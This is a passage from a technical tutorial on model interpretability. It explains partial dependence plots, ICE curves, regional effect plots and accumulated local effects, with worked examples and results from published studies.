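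The small marks along the horizontal axis show where the data lie. They are usually deciles, which divide the rows into ten equal groups, so the curve rests on few rows over a long stretch without marks. By default, scikit-learn's *PartialDependenceDisplay* draws these marks and computes the curve at 100 equally spaced points from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the feature. The plot therefore omits any turn in the sparse lowest or highest 5% of the data. This may be one reason why scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence Plots*, an older page that repeats the California example, finds that the average number of rooms has no strong influence on price, although the two models may also differ.

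The grid can hide a shape in the middle of the range too. If we had computed the example above only at x = −1 and x = 1, both heights would have been 2 and the line would have been flat. In *WOODELF++*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) give the example of a model of television audiences with a spike between 11:30 and 13:00, which a grid with points at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 would miss. They also imagine a fraud model that reacts to a salary of exactly 60,000, the field's default value, which even 1,000 grid points might miss.

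For models made of decision trees, they propose using every split threshold on the feature as a grid point, because the prediction can only change at those thresholds. They call the result a full PDP. For the transaction amount in a fraud detection model, this grid had 66 points and reproduced every jump, while a grid of 100 evenly spaced points missed some.

### Two features at once

The same algorithm works for a pair of features. We overwrite both columns with each combination of grid values and draw the averages as a heat map or a contour plot. Plotting house age with people per household shows why the curve for house age in California was nearly flat. Age has a strong effect on the predicted value in neighbourhoods with fewer than two people per household, but makes almost no difference in those with more than two. The curve for age alone averages over both groups.

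For the bicycle data, scikit-learn plots temperature and humidity together. Rentals depend mainly on humidity above 20 °C and on both features below it. They rise steeply towards 20 °C in dry air but much more gently when humidity is above 70%, so the position and sharpness of the bend in the temperature curve depend on humidity. To test how much such interactions matter, the developers retrained the boosted trees without them. R² on the test year fell from 0.62 to 0.38, and the humidity curve developed spikes that the developers suspect come from overfitting. The number of spikes shown depends on the plot's grid.

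The two-feature partial dependence can also be split into main effects and an interaction term at any point of the plot. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024), the average prediction is 5, the features' separate effects are +5 and −2, and the two-feature partial dependence is 12, so the interaction adds the remaining 4.

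When two features are correlated, parts of their two-feature plot have no data. Marks along the axes don't reveal these gaps, because two values can each be common but never occur together. Greenwell's package can restrict the plot to the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every observed pair.

### Log-odds and probabilities

Many models that predict a probability p work internally with the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts log-odds of s back into a probability. Suppose one unit of a feature always adds 1 to the log-odds:

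| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The effect is a straight line in log-odds. As the log-odds rise from 0 to 3 in steps of 1, the probability rises by 0.23, 0.15 and 0.07, which looks like diminishing returns. If the log-odds run from −3 to 0 instead, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50, and the same straight line seems to accelerate.

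A turn in a curve is more robust than a plateau to a change between log-odds and probability. Probability always rises with log-odds, so if the curve for a single row is U-shaped on one scale, it is U-shaped on the other, with its lowest point in the same place. This is less certain for a PDP, because averaging log-odds and then converting to probability gives a different result from averaging the probabilities. For example, two rows with log-odds of 0 and 4 have average log-odds of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average of their probabilities is 0.74.

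The probability scale is better for estimating how many more patients will fall ill. Log-odds are better for checking whether the model has learned a bend, because a logistic regression without interactions gives straight lines on that scale. The choice of scale also matters for prices. Hastie and colleagues also fitted their house price model to the logarithm of the price, and a rising straight line on that scale is a curve in dollars that gets steadily steeper.

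Software often chooses the scale without drawing attention to it. In Greenwell's package, the default for classifiers is the logarithm of the class's probability minus the average log probability over all classes, which for two classes is half the log-odds. In scikit-learn, the default is the probability, except for models that qualify for a faster computation, where it is the model's raw score. For gradient-boosted classifiers, the raw score is the log-odds. With the default settings, the plot for a neural network can therefore show a bend where the plot for a set of boosted trees shows a straight line, even if the two models make identical predictions.

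### The cost in model calls

A PDP needs one prediction for every row at every grid value. Wettenstein and colleagues use a fraud detection data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features. With 100 grid values, one feature takes 47 million predictions and all 397 take almost 19 billion. Plots for pairs of features take even more, since each grid has 100 × 100 cells and there are 78,606 pairs.

The simplest ways to reduce computation are to use a random subset of the rows, as Friedman suggests, or a coarser grid. In a data set on Boston house prices, the average number of rooms takes 446 different values, and Greenwell notes that far fewer grid points give reasonable results.

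For decision trees, Friedman also proposed a shortcut that works without going back to the data. It starts at the top of the tree and follows the branches down. At a split on x, it takes the branch that matches the grid value. At a split on any other feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. It then takes the weighted average of the values at the ends of the branches. The shortcut is very fast, and scikit-learn uses it by default for gradient-boosted trees.

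Liu and colleagues show that the shortcut can be wrong when features are correlated, however much data there is. For example, suppose z is 1 in one of the four rows with negative x and in three of the four rows with positive x, and 0 in the rest. Two trees both predict 10 when z = 1 and 0 otherwise. The first splits only on z, and the shortcut correctly gives 5 for any x. The second splits needlessly on the sign of x before splitting on z. For negative x, the shortcut takes the left branch, where a quarter of the rows have z = 1, and gives 2.5. For positive x, it gives 7.5. The second tree's plot therefore shows predictions rising with x, although x never affects them.

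FastPD, Liu and colleagues' algorithm, is fast and correct. For each end point (leaf) of a tree, it computes the share of all rows whose other features would lead there if the tree ignored its splits on x. In the example, half of all rows have z = 1, so the second tree also gives 5 everywhere. These shares don't depend on the grid value, so one pass over the data is enough for the whole grid, and the running time grows with the number of rows plus the number of grid points instead of their product.

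Wettenstein and colleagues' Woodelf++ algorithm speeds this up further by rewriting the trees as logical formulas, in which a feature is either fixed at its grid value or takes its values from the data. The researchers timed it on the fraud data with a model of 100 trees, using ordinary processors. For the comparison, they extended FastPD to handle a separate grid.

| Exact plots for the fraud model | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
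|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature, 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| Every feature, 100 grid values | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Every feature, all split thresholds | 59.3 minutes | 98 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| Every pair of features, 5 × 5 grid | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

Woodelf++ is about 240 times as fast as scikit-learn's exact method with 5 grid values, 4,600 times with 100, and 160,000 times for pairs. It is five to eight times as fast as FastPD on these tasks and on a second data set with 4.9 million rows. With either of the newer algorithms, a finer grid adds almost no computing time, which removes the main reason for using a coarse one.

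Both depend on the structure of decision trees, so computing the curve for a neural network still requires every prediction. As a workaround, Liu and colleagues mention training a tree model to imitate the network's predictions and applying FastPD to the tree model. The resulting curve describes the tree model, so it may show a bend that is absent from the network's own curve.

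## Individual curves behind a flat average

A partial dependence plot averages over all rows, and rows can respond to the same feature in opposite directions. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, built a simulation in which the average hides a strong effect. They drew 1,000 rows with three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and generated the outcome as

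Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·I + noise

where I is 1 if X₃ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. For rows with a negative X₃, each unit of X₂ lowers Y by 5. For the other rows it raises Y by 5, because −5 + 10 = 5.

The researchers fitted boosted trees to these data, and the PDP for X₂ was almost flat. To see why, suppose the model has learned the formula exactly. We fix X₂ at some value x and average over the other two features. X₁ averages 0 and I averages ½, so

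PD(x) = 0.2·0 − 5x + 10x·½ = 0

for every x. In a finite sample, the share p of rows with X₃ of at least 0 is rarely exactly half, and the PDP has a slope of 10p − 5. If p happens to be 52%, the slope is 0.2, the same as for X₁. The PDPs would then make X₁ and X₂ look equally weak, although X₂ moves every single prediction 25 times as much.

### One curve for every row

Goldstein and colleagues address this by leaving out the averaging. An ICE plot draws a separate curve for each row from the same predictions as a PDP, so it needs no extra model calls. In the table for f = x² + z in the previous section, each of the three columns before the average is an ICE curve. In the simulation, the ICE plot for X₂ has two bundles of nearly straight lines, one rising and one falling, which cross to form an X.

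The PDP for X₃ is also flat. Each row's ICE curve for X₃ jumps at zero by 10 times the row's X₂. These jumps range from −10 to 10 and cancel on average.

Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare, so ICE plots have two variants. Centred ICE subtracts from each curve its value at a reference point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature. If we centre the curves for X₂ at −1, they all start at 0 and fan out to about +10 and −10 at the right edge. A centred curve's height at any feature value is the change in that row's prediction from the reference point.

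Derivative ICE plots the slope of each curve. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, all the slopes fall on one line. Where the slopes differ, there is an interaction, and a plot of their standard deviation underneath makes such places easy to find. For X₃, the slopes differ only between about −0.025 and 0.025, which correctly puts the threshold at zero.

### The age of homes in Boston

Goldstein and colleagues also fitted a random forest to the Boston housing data to predict the median home value of each census tract. They describe the feature age as the average age of a tract's homes, but in the data it is the percentage of owner-occupied homes built before 1940. The PDP for age is nearly flat, falling slightly towards the right.

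The centred ICE curves spread out in both directions, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of home values ($5,000 to $50,000 in 1970s prices), or about $6,300. In the derivative plot, the slopes are close to zero for every tract below an age of about 60, and above 60 some are positive and others negative. When the researchers coloured the curves by number of rooms, tracts with more rooms than the median mostly rose in value with age, and those with fewer mostly fell. An analyst who saw only the PDP would probably have dropped age as unimportant.

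The data set has fallen out of use, though it is common in older papers on feature effects. David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld, the economists who compiled it for a 1978 study of air pollution and house prices, included a column equal to 1000(B − 0.63)², where B is the proportion of Black residents in the town. They expected prices to fall as B rose from a low level and to rise again at high levels because of segregation, so they built a U-shaped effect of race into the data. The formula also makes some of the original proportions impossible to recover, since a value of 100 could mean 31% or 95%. The scikit-learn developers removed the data set from their library in 2022 because of this column.

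### Steps that average to a straight line

Averaging can also change the shape of an effect when all rows respond in the same direction. Suppose a model predicts whether a drug will work, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each patient's prediction jumps from 0 to 1 at a dose that depends on other features, such as weight. Here are four patients with thresholds at doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Dose | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Patient D | Average |
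|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each patient gets the whole benefit from one particular unit of dose and nothing from the other three, but the average rises by 0.25 with every unit, as if each unit helped everyone a little.

The general result follows from the definition of the PDP as the mean of the ICE curves. If row i jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold tᵢ, the average at x is the share of rows that have already jumped:

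PD(x) = (number of rows with tᵢ ≤ x) / n

The PDP here is the distribution function of the thresholds, so it is a straight line if they are evenly spread and an S-curve if their distribution is bell-shaped. If most thresholds are low and a few are high, the PDP shows diminishing returns. For example, if four of eight patients start responding at a dose of 1, two at 2, one at 3 and one at 4, the average responses at doses 0 to 4 are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1.

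The second difference of the PDP is the average of the second differences of the individual curves, so the PDP can be straight where individual curves bend. At a dose of 2, the second difference is −1 for patient B, +1 for patient C and 0 for the other two, so the PDP is straight there although the curves for B and C bend sharply.

The same mechanism can produce a U-shaped PDP when no individual row has a U-shaped curve. Suppose half the rows drop from 1 to 0 at thresholds spread between 0 and 4, and the other half jump from 0 to 1 at thresholds between 6 and 10. The PDP falls from 0.5 to 0, stays there, and climbs back to 0.5. In a health model, this could mean that cold is dangerous for some patients and heat for others, and nobody is at risk from both.

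Averaging also blurs smooth effects. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard test function that contains the term 10·sin(πx₁x₂), with both features between 0 and 1. When x₂ is 0.5, this term rises with x₁ and levels off at 10. When x₂ is 1, it rises to 10 at x₁ = 0.5 and drops back to 0 at x₁ = 1. The average over all values of x₂ rises to 7.2 near x₁ = 0.74 and then slips to 6.4. The PDP therefore shows a slight decline at high x₁, but the curves for half of the rows never decline, and some fall all the way back to 0.

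### Parabolas that cancel

A U-shaped effect can disappear from the PDP altogether. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, simulate

Y = x₁²·x₂·(1 + x₃) + noise

with three independent, normally distributed features. Both x₂ and x₃ have an average of −1. For each row, the effect of x₁ is a parabola multiplied by the row's value of x₂(1 + x₃). A row with x₂ = −1 and x₃ = −0.2 has the inverted U −0.8x₁², and one with x₂ = −1 and x₃ = −1.8 has the U 0.8x₁². Because 1 + x₃ averages zero, the partial dependence is

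PD(x₁) = x₁²·(−1)·0 = 0

The researchers tuned several kinds of model, including boosted trees, and refitted each to 100,000 new rows. Every model's PDP for x₁ was close to zero, so the flat line doesn't come from a poor fit or a shortage of data.

Friedman's rule says that a PDP recovers the shape of a factor in a product up to a multiplicative constant. Here that constant is zero, so the PDP is flat. A two-feature plot reveals the parabolas only if we choose the right second feature. The partial dependence for x₁ and x₂ together is also zero everywhere, whereas for x₁ and x₃ it is −x₁²(1 + x₃), which shows the parabolas switching from opening upward to opening downward as x₃ rises past −1. The ICE curves show parabolas opening both ways without our having to guess the second feature.

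Liu and Hiabu propose avoiding the problem by training a different kind of model, which consists of a few stages. Each stage is one product of positive one-feature functions minus another. Since the factors in a product are all positive, its partial dependence can't cancel, and the two products in a stage can be plotted separately. In the simulation, these plots recovered the quadratic effect of x₁. They compared interpretable models on 27 data sets, and theirs was the most accurate on 5 and among the top three on 17. But the model can't explain an existing black box, and refitting it can give different factors that predict about equally well.

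### Parallel curves and additive effects

ICE curves can also confirm that a PDP is trustworthy. If the model is additive in the feature x, so that f = g(x) + h(other features), every ICE curve is g(x) shifted up or down by a constant. The curves are therefore parallel, and the PDP has the same shape as each of them. If that shape is a U, its lowest point is at the same value of x for every row. Friedman's income model has no interactions, so its inverted U for age applies to every customer in the survey.

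Goldstein and colleagues tested this on 1,000 rows with Y = X₁² + X₂ + noise. They fitted a model that could learn an interaction between the two features, and its ICE curves for X₁ were nearly parallel parabolas. The PDP alone could not have shown that the curves were parallel, since many different sets of individual curves can average to a parabola.

Curves that are parallel in log-odds bend differently for low-risk and high-risk patients when plotted as probabilities, but changing the scale can't turn a steadily rising curve into a U. In the heart disease model of Padmanabhan and colleagues, the ICE curves for oldpeak diverge around 0. Some are U-shaped, while others rise or fall throughout. The soft threshold in the PDP for this feature is therefore an average of several shapes, and the scale doesn't explain why they differ.

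### Bends in the curves that aren't real

Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that differences between ICE curves can come from noise or overfitting. This could be true of their own forest, because they fitted it to the whole data set and didn't test it on new patients.

Extrapolation can also produce false shapes. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the quality scores of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The PDP for pH rises in a straight line, but the individual curves for many low-alcohol wines are U-shaped, with the predicted score falling and then rising as pH increases. A dot on each curve marks the wine's actual pH, and the rising arm of the U has no dots because no low-alcohol wine in the data had such a high pH. The model had probably carried over the upward trend from the stronger wines. Without the dots, a reader could mistake the U for a real pattern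 in low-alcohol wines.

To check whether an interaction exists in the data and not just in the model, Goldstein and colleagues suggest a line-up, like the one in which a witness tries to pick out a suspect:

1. Fit an additive model to the data, with one function for the feature of interest and another for all the remaining features.
2. Shuffle its errors and add them back to its predictions. This gives an artificial outcome without interactions.
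3. Train the original type of black box on the artificial outcome and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and hide the real one among them.
5. Ask somebody to find the plot that looks different. The chance of picking the real one by luck is 1 in 20.

They applied this to a trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model's PDP for treatment was flat, so the two treatments seemed equally good on average. The ICE curves showed predicted differences of up to 3 points in either direction on a symptom scale, almost 20% of the observed range. Married patients generally did better with therapy and unmarried ones with the drug. In the line-up, the real plot was easy to tell apart from the artificial ones. The real plot for the effect of pH on wine was easy to confuse with one of the artificial plots,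 and the researchers consider the evidence for an interaction there modest.

### Splitting the rows into regions

One common objection to ICE plots is that thousands of overlapping curves form a solid band. One implementation draws only ten curves, chosen by the deciles of the outcome, which *SpICE* (2023) criticises as an oversimplification. The paper recommends a larger sample that represents different parts of the data, drawn with semi-transparent lines.

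The second is that ICE curves reveal an interaction without naming the feature responsible. Colouring the curves by another feature, as with rooms in Boston, works if we try the right one and the pattern is simple. *VINE* (2019) instead sorts the curves into clusters with similar slopes and then looks for a description of each cluster, but such clusters can be misleading. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, search directly for splits in the data that make the curves in each part as similar as possible. Their algorithm, GADGET, works like a decision tree:

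1. Compute the ICE curves for the feature of interest and subtract each curve's own average, so that parallel curves coincide.
2. At each grid point, add up the squared distances between the curves and their mean. The sum over the whole grid measures how much the curves disagree.
3. For every candidate feature and split point, divide the rows into two groups and compute the disagreement within each group.
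4. Choose the split with the smallest total, and repeat the procedure inside each group until further splits bring little improvement.
5. Draw a separate PDP, called a regional effect plot, for each final group.

Suppose a model predicts 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ is positive and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise. We take a grid of −1, 0 and 1 for x₁, and four rows with x₃ = −0.8, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. After step 1, the first two rows have the curve 3, 0, −3 and the last two have −3, 0, 3. The mean curve is zero, so each row contributes 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 to the disagreement, for a total of 72. The table compares several splits. The x₂ split puts a rising and a falling curve in each group.

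| Split | Disagreement in the two groups | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72 |
| x₂ | 36 and 36 | 72 |
| x₃ at −0.5 | 0 and 48 | 48 |
| x₃ at 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The algorithm splits on x₃ at 0, and the two regional plots are straight lines with slopes of −3 and 3. When Herbinger and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 noisy rows from this formula, GADGET split once, at x₃ = −0.003. This removed 98.6% of the variation between the curves for x₁.

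They also applied it to hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, using a random forest with ten features. To find which features interact, they shuffled the rental counts 200 times, retrained the forest each time, and measured how much the curves disagreed by chance. Only the hour and whether the day was a working day showed significantly more disagreement in the model trained on the real counts. Because the weather features are correlated, they used ALE curves for the regional plots. A single split, between working days and other days, removed 88% of the disagreement for these two features. On working days, rentals peak in the rush hours and dip around noon and in the afternoon, and on other days the pattern is reversed. The peaks at about 7 am and 6 pm in scikit-learn's plots are probably the working-day pattern, which dominates an average over all days.

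When the researchers added temperature as a candidate for splitting, GADGET split the working days by temperature, which reduced the disagreement among the individual curves for hour by a further 15%. The shuffling test alone would have left temperature out, so features that domain knowledge suggests are worth adding as candidates.

Regional plots can separate differently shaped effects of the same feature. In a model that Herbinger and colleagues trained to predict high COMPAS risk scores, the average predicted risk falls with age. Among defendants with few prior crimes, it falls quickly and then stays low from about age 32, so the effect saturates. Among those with more than four prior crimes, it falls only slowly.

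The method chooses one split at a time, so it can miss interactions that appear only after two. In Liu and Hiabu's example, splitting at x₃ = −1 helps because x₂ is usually negative. If x₂ averaged zero, no single split on x₂ or x₃ would reduce the disagreement, and the algorithm could stop without making any split. When features are correlated, the method may also split on a stand-in for the feature that interacts, as *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) notes. The regional curves can still be right in that case, but their labels may suggest the wrong explanation. Many splits also bring back the clutter, because each small group gets its own plot.

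### Scores from individual curves

Looking at every ICE plot takes time when a model has many features, so Palar and colleagues turn the curves into scores. They compute the standard deviation of each ICE curve and then average these values, whereas the importance score mentioned earlier uses the standard deviation of the PDP. This way, rising and falling curves no longer cancel. They also report how much the standard deviations vary between curves. Here are their results for Goldstein and colleagues' simulation.

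| Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the PDP | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Average standard deviation of the ICE curves | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Variation between the ICE curves | 0 | 0 | 1.449 |

The ICE-based score restores X₂ and X₃ to the top of the ranking. It is never smaller than the PDP-based score, because the standard deviation of an average of curves can't exceed the average of their standard deviations. Palar and colleagues prove this for several classes of function and take equal scores to mean no interaction.

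That reading isn't always safe. In the model f = x₁²·x₂ with x₂ always positive, the curves for x₁ are parabolas of different heights, and the first two scores are equal despite the interaction. The third score detects this interaction because the heights differ. But it can miss others, as the zero for X₂ shows. Slopes of +5 and −5 have the same standard deviation, so the variation is zero even though the effect reverses between rows. If the first two scores are equal and the third is also zero, the centred curves must all be identical.

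The longer test function, which contains the sine term, also includes 20(x₃ − 0.5)², a parabola that doesn't depend on any other feature. For x₃, the PDP-based and ICE-based scores are both 1.509 and the variation is zero. These numbers aren't enough to identify the effect as a parabola, but together they confirm that the U in the PDP holds for every row.

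## Two correlated features and accumulated local effects

When two features move together, PDPs and ICE curves have to extrapolate, as with the twenty-year-olds who had the blood pressure of pensioners. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, measured the damage in a simulation with 200 rows and two features. They placed the rows evenly along the line x₂ = x₁, between about 0 and 1, and added a separate random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each feature. The outcome has no noise:

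Y = X₁ + X₂²

So the effect of x₁ is a straight line and that of x₂ is the right half of a parabola. Apley and Zhu fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, about the best size according to cross-validation (repeated testing on rows left out of the fitting). The PDPs were much too high at small values of x₁ and too low at small values of x₂. Averaging the predictions of nearby rows gave x₁ and x₂ almost the same curve. Only the ALE plot, which they were introducing, came close to both the line and the parabola.

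### Predictions in the empty corners

The PDP at x₁ = 0.2 pairs that value with the x₂ of all 200 rows, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Few of these pairs resemble the data. If we pair values of the two features at random, they differ by more than 0.2 in 64% of pairs, compared with about one row in 200 in the simulated data.

Apley and Zhu's slides, *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models*, show the top of the tree, cut down to eight leaves. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9, this tree predicts 1.62, but the formula gives 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. Every training row with a high x₂ also had a high x₁, so the tree could only average rows where both were high. In the opposite corner, at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, it predicts 0.36, but the formula gives 0.94.

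These errors distort the PDPs. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the true effects of x₁ and x₂ both rise by 0.6, but if the other feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the small tree's PDP rises by only 0.12 for x₁ and by 0.83 for x₂. Part of the effect of x₁ has moved to x₂. This barely reduces the tree's accuracy, because the two features are nearly interchangeable within the narrow band of data.

A good test score doesn't show that a PDP is accurate, because the test rows come from the same band as the training rows. Apley and Zhu repeated the experiment with noise in the outcome, a small neural network, and 50 fresh data sets. The networks had a cross-validated R² between 0.965 and 0.975, and the best possible value was 0.972. Many of their PDPs were still too inaccurate to be useful, while the ALE plots were close to the true effects every time.

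Extrapolation can also occur when features are independent. Molnar and colleagues point out that if a feature has a few outliers, an evenly spaced grid puts many points in the gap between the outliers and the other rows. They add that extrapolating is the right choice if we want to know how a model reacts to inputs outside its data. For example, someone about to use the tree on data where x₁ and x₂ are no longer correlated should want to see its odd predictions in the corners.

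### The conditional average

The obvious repair is to average only the rows whose x₁ is already close to the value of interest. This is the grouping method mentioned earlier, and Apley and Zhu call its curve a marginal plot, or M plot. (Some software uses "marginal plot" for a PDP.) It doesn't extrapolate, since it uses only real rows. But rows with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, so their average prediction contains the effects of both features:

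M(x₁) = x₁ + average of X₂² among rows near x₁ ≈ x₁ + x₁²

The M plot for x₂ is about x₂ + x₂², the same curve as for x₁. Both plots rise by 1.2 between 0.2 and 0.8, twice the true amount, and the straight effect of x₁ looks curved. Regression has the same problem, known as omitted variable bias. If we leave out x₂, the coefficient of x₁ includes part of x₂'s effect.

### Adding up small differences

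ALE plots also use only nearby rows, but they average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For a smooth model, the definition is

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the smallest value of x₁ up to the point of interest. At each z, we take the slope of the model in the direction of x₁ and average it over the rows that have x₁ = z. Adding up these average slopes from left to right gives a curve, and the constant shifts it so that its average over the data is zero. For models with jumps, such as trees, the definition replaces slopes with differences over ever narrower intervals.

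With real data, the calculation has five steps:

1. Cut the feature's range into K intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row, compute two predictions, one with the feature at the left edge of the row's interval and one with it at the right edge. Leave the other features alone, and subtract the first prediction from the second.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
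4. Add up the averages from left to right, which gives the height of the curve at each edge.
5. Subtract the average height over all rows.

We can work out a U-shaped effect by hand for the model f(x, z) = x² + 2z, where z tends to rise with x. The three intervals for x have edges at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a row that lies on an edge belongs to the interval on its left.

| x | z | Interval | Prediction at left edge | Prediction at right edge | Difference |
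|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | −3 to −1 | 3 | −5 | −8 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 to −1 | 7 | −1 | −8 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 to 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 15 | 8 |

The interval averages are −8, 0 and 8. Accumulating them from 0 at the left end gives heights of 0, −8, −8 and 0 at the four edges. Apley and Zhu's formula centres the curve by assigning each row the height at the right edge of its interval and subtracting the average of these heights, (−8 − 8 − 8 − 8 + 0 + 0)/6 = −5.33. The centred heights are 5.33, −2.67, −2.67 and 5.33, which form a U with a flat bottom.

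The conditional average of the same rows is −1.5 in the first interval, 2.5 in the second and 11.5 in the third. It rises throughout, so it doesn't show the U. The ALE plot still shows the U because both predictions for a row use the same value of z, and the term 2z cancels when we subtract them.

Like the PDP, the ALE plot recovers the shape of each feature's effect if the model is additive. The formula in Apley and Zhu's simulation is additive, but the fitted tree is not, because its errors in the corners act like an interaction between x₁ and x₂. The PDP averages over the tree's predictions in those corners, while the ALE plot uses almost none of them.

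### Cost, and the temperature for cycling

An ALE plot needs two predictions per row, however many intervals it has, while a PDP with 100 grid values needs 100. For a pair of features, ALE needs 4 predictions per row and the PDP needs 10,000. Apley and Zhu timed both methods on the hourly bicycle rentals, using a neural network on a laptop. Every ALE plot took less than a second, while a PDP took about 5 seconds for one feature and 8 minutes for a pair. For tree models, the fast algorithms described earlier remove most of this difference.

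In the same network, which has 11 features, the two methods give different shapes for the effect of "feeling temperature", a measure that accounts for humidity and wind. The ALE plot shows rentals rising up to about 26 °C and then steadily falling, an inverted U, while the PDP keeps rising even beyond 40 °C. Feeling temperature is strongly correlated with other features, such as the actual temperature and the month, so the PDP at 40 °C includes predictions for January days with a feeling temperature of 40 °C.

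Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. This is weaker evidence than they had in the simulation, where they knew the right answer. The network also takes actual temperature as a separate feature, which the ALE plot holds fixed while feeling temperature changes across an interval. The peak at 26 °C therefore describes only one of two temperature effects, and we would need to combine both to find the best weather for rentals.

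### Permuting a feature extrapolates too

Shuffling a column for permutation importance breaks its link with the other features. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, later extended with Zhou) gives the example of a model with both gender and pregnancy as features. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

A simulation measured the effect using a linear outcome with ten features. The first five all had a coefficient of 1, so they should have tied in importance. They did tie in random forests, neural networks and linear models when all the features were independent. But when the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models kept the correct order.

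The explanation is the same as for the PDP. In a smaller simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect. Within the band of data, a random forest's predictions barely changed with x₂. Outside it, each tree predicted the average of a distant group of rows, sometimes from the low end of the band and sometimes from the high end. Shuffling x₂ moved many rows into these regions, so the predictions changed and x₂ seemed to matter. Linear models avoid this problem when the true effect is straight, because a line that fits well inside the data is then also accurate outside it.

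Hooker and Mentch found that ICE curves have the same problem, and that those of the neural networks were far from the true relationship. They recommend alternatives such as retraining the model without the feature, or shuffling the feature only among rows with similar values of the other features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) add other options in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, including a restricted design for ALE plots and knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations but carry no extra information about the outcome. They report that these strategies reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

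### What an ALE curve doesn't describe

An ALE plot shows the average change in prediction across each interval of a feature, for rows that are already in that interval. The curve joins many of these short steps, each averaged over different rows. Apley and Zhu warn, even for additive models, against reading it as the path of a single row's prediction as its feature moves from one end of the range to the other. In their simulation, moving x₂ from 0 to 1 with x₁ fixed at 0.5 would cross the band of data only around x₂ = 0.5, and the model is unreliable on the rest of the path.

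This matters most when features interact. Apley and Zhu consider the model f = x₁x₂, where both features have a standard normal distribution and a correlation of ρ. For any single row, the effect of x₁ is a straight line with a slope of x₂. The average x₂ among rows with x₁ = z is ρz, so these slopes add up to

ALE(x₁) = ½ρ(x₁² − 1)

With ρ = 0.9, the ALE curve is U-shaped, with values of 1.35 at x₁ = −2, −0.45 at 0 and 1.35 at 2, although no row has a U-shaped response. The PDP is flat at zero. The ALE curve is partly justified, because rows with a negative x₁ usually have a negative x₂ too, so raising x₁ slightly lowers their predictions. When x₁ is positive, x₂ usually is too, and raising x₁ slightly raises the predictions. Apley and Zhu suggest that the U may be more revealing than the flat line, but they consider the debate largely academic, since with such a strong interaction neither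 curve should be interpreted without a plot of both features.

ALE plots for pairs of features are easy to misread because they show only the interaction unless we add the main effects back. In the bicycle model, the interaction plot for hour and weather seems to show that bad weather increases rentals around midnight. With the main effects included, the plot shows that worse weather lowers rentals at every hour, most of all in the rush hours.

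Importance scores based on ALE can also reveal interactions. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) computes such scores for bicycle rentals, and they rank the hour as by far the most important feature, as permutation and Shapley scores do. Apley and Zhu report that the working-day indicator ranks second of 11 features by total importance but last by main effect alone. Almost all of its influence must therefore come from interactions, mainly with the hour and the temperature, so its ALE main-effect plot would show very little of that influence.

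### Choosing the intervals

The shape of an ALE curve depends on the number of intervals. In the hand-worked example, a single interval from −3 to 3 would give a difference of 0 for every row because x² is 9 at both ends, so the U would disappear. Wide intervals also bring back extrapolation, since they move rows further from their real values. Narrow intervals contain few rows, so their averages are noisy.

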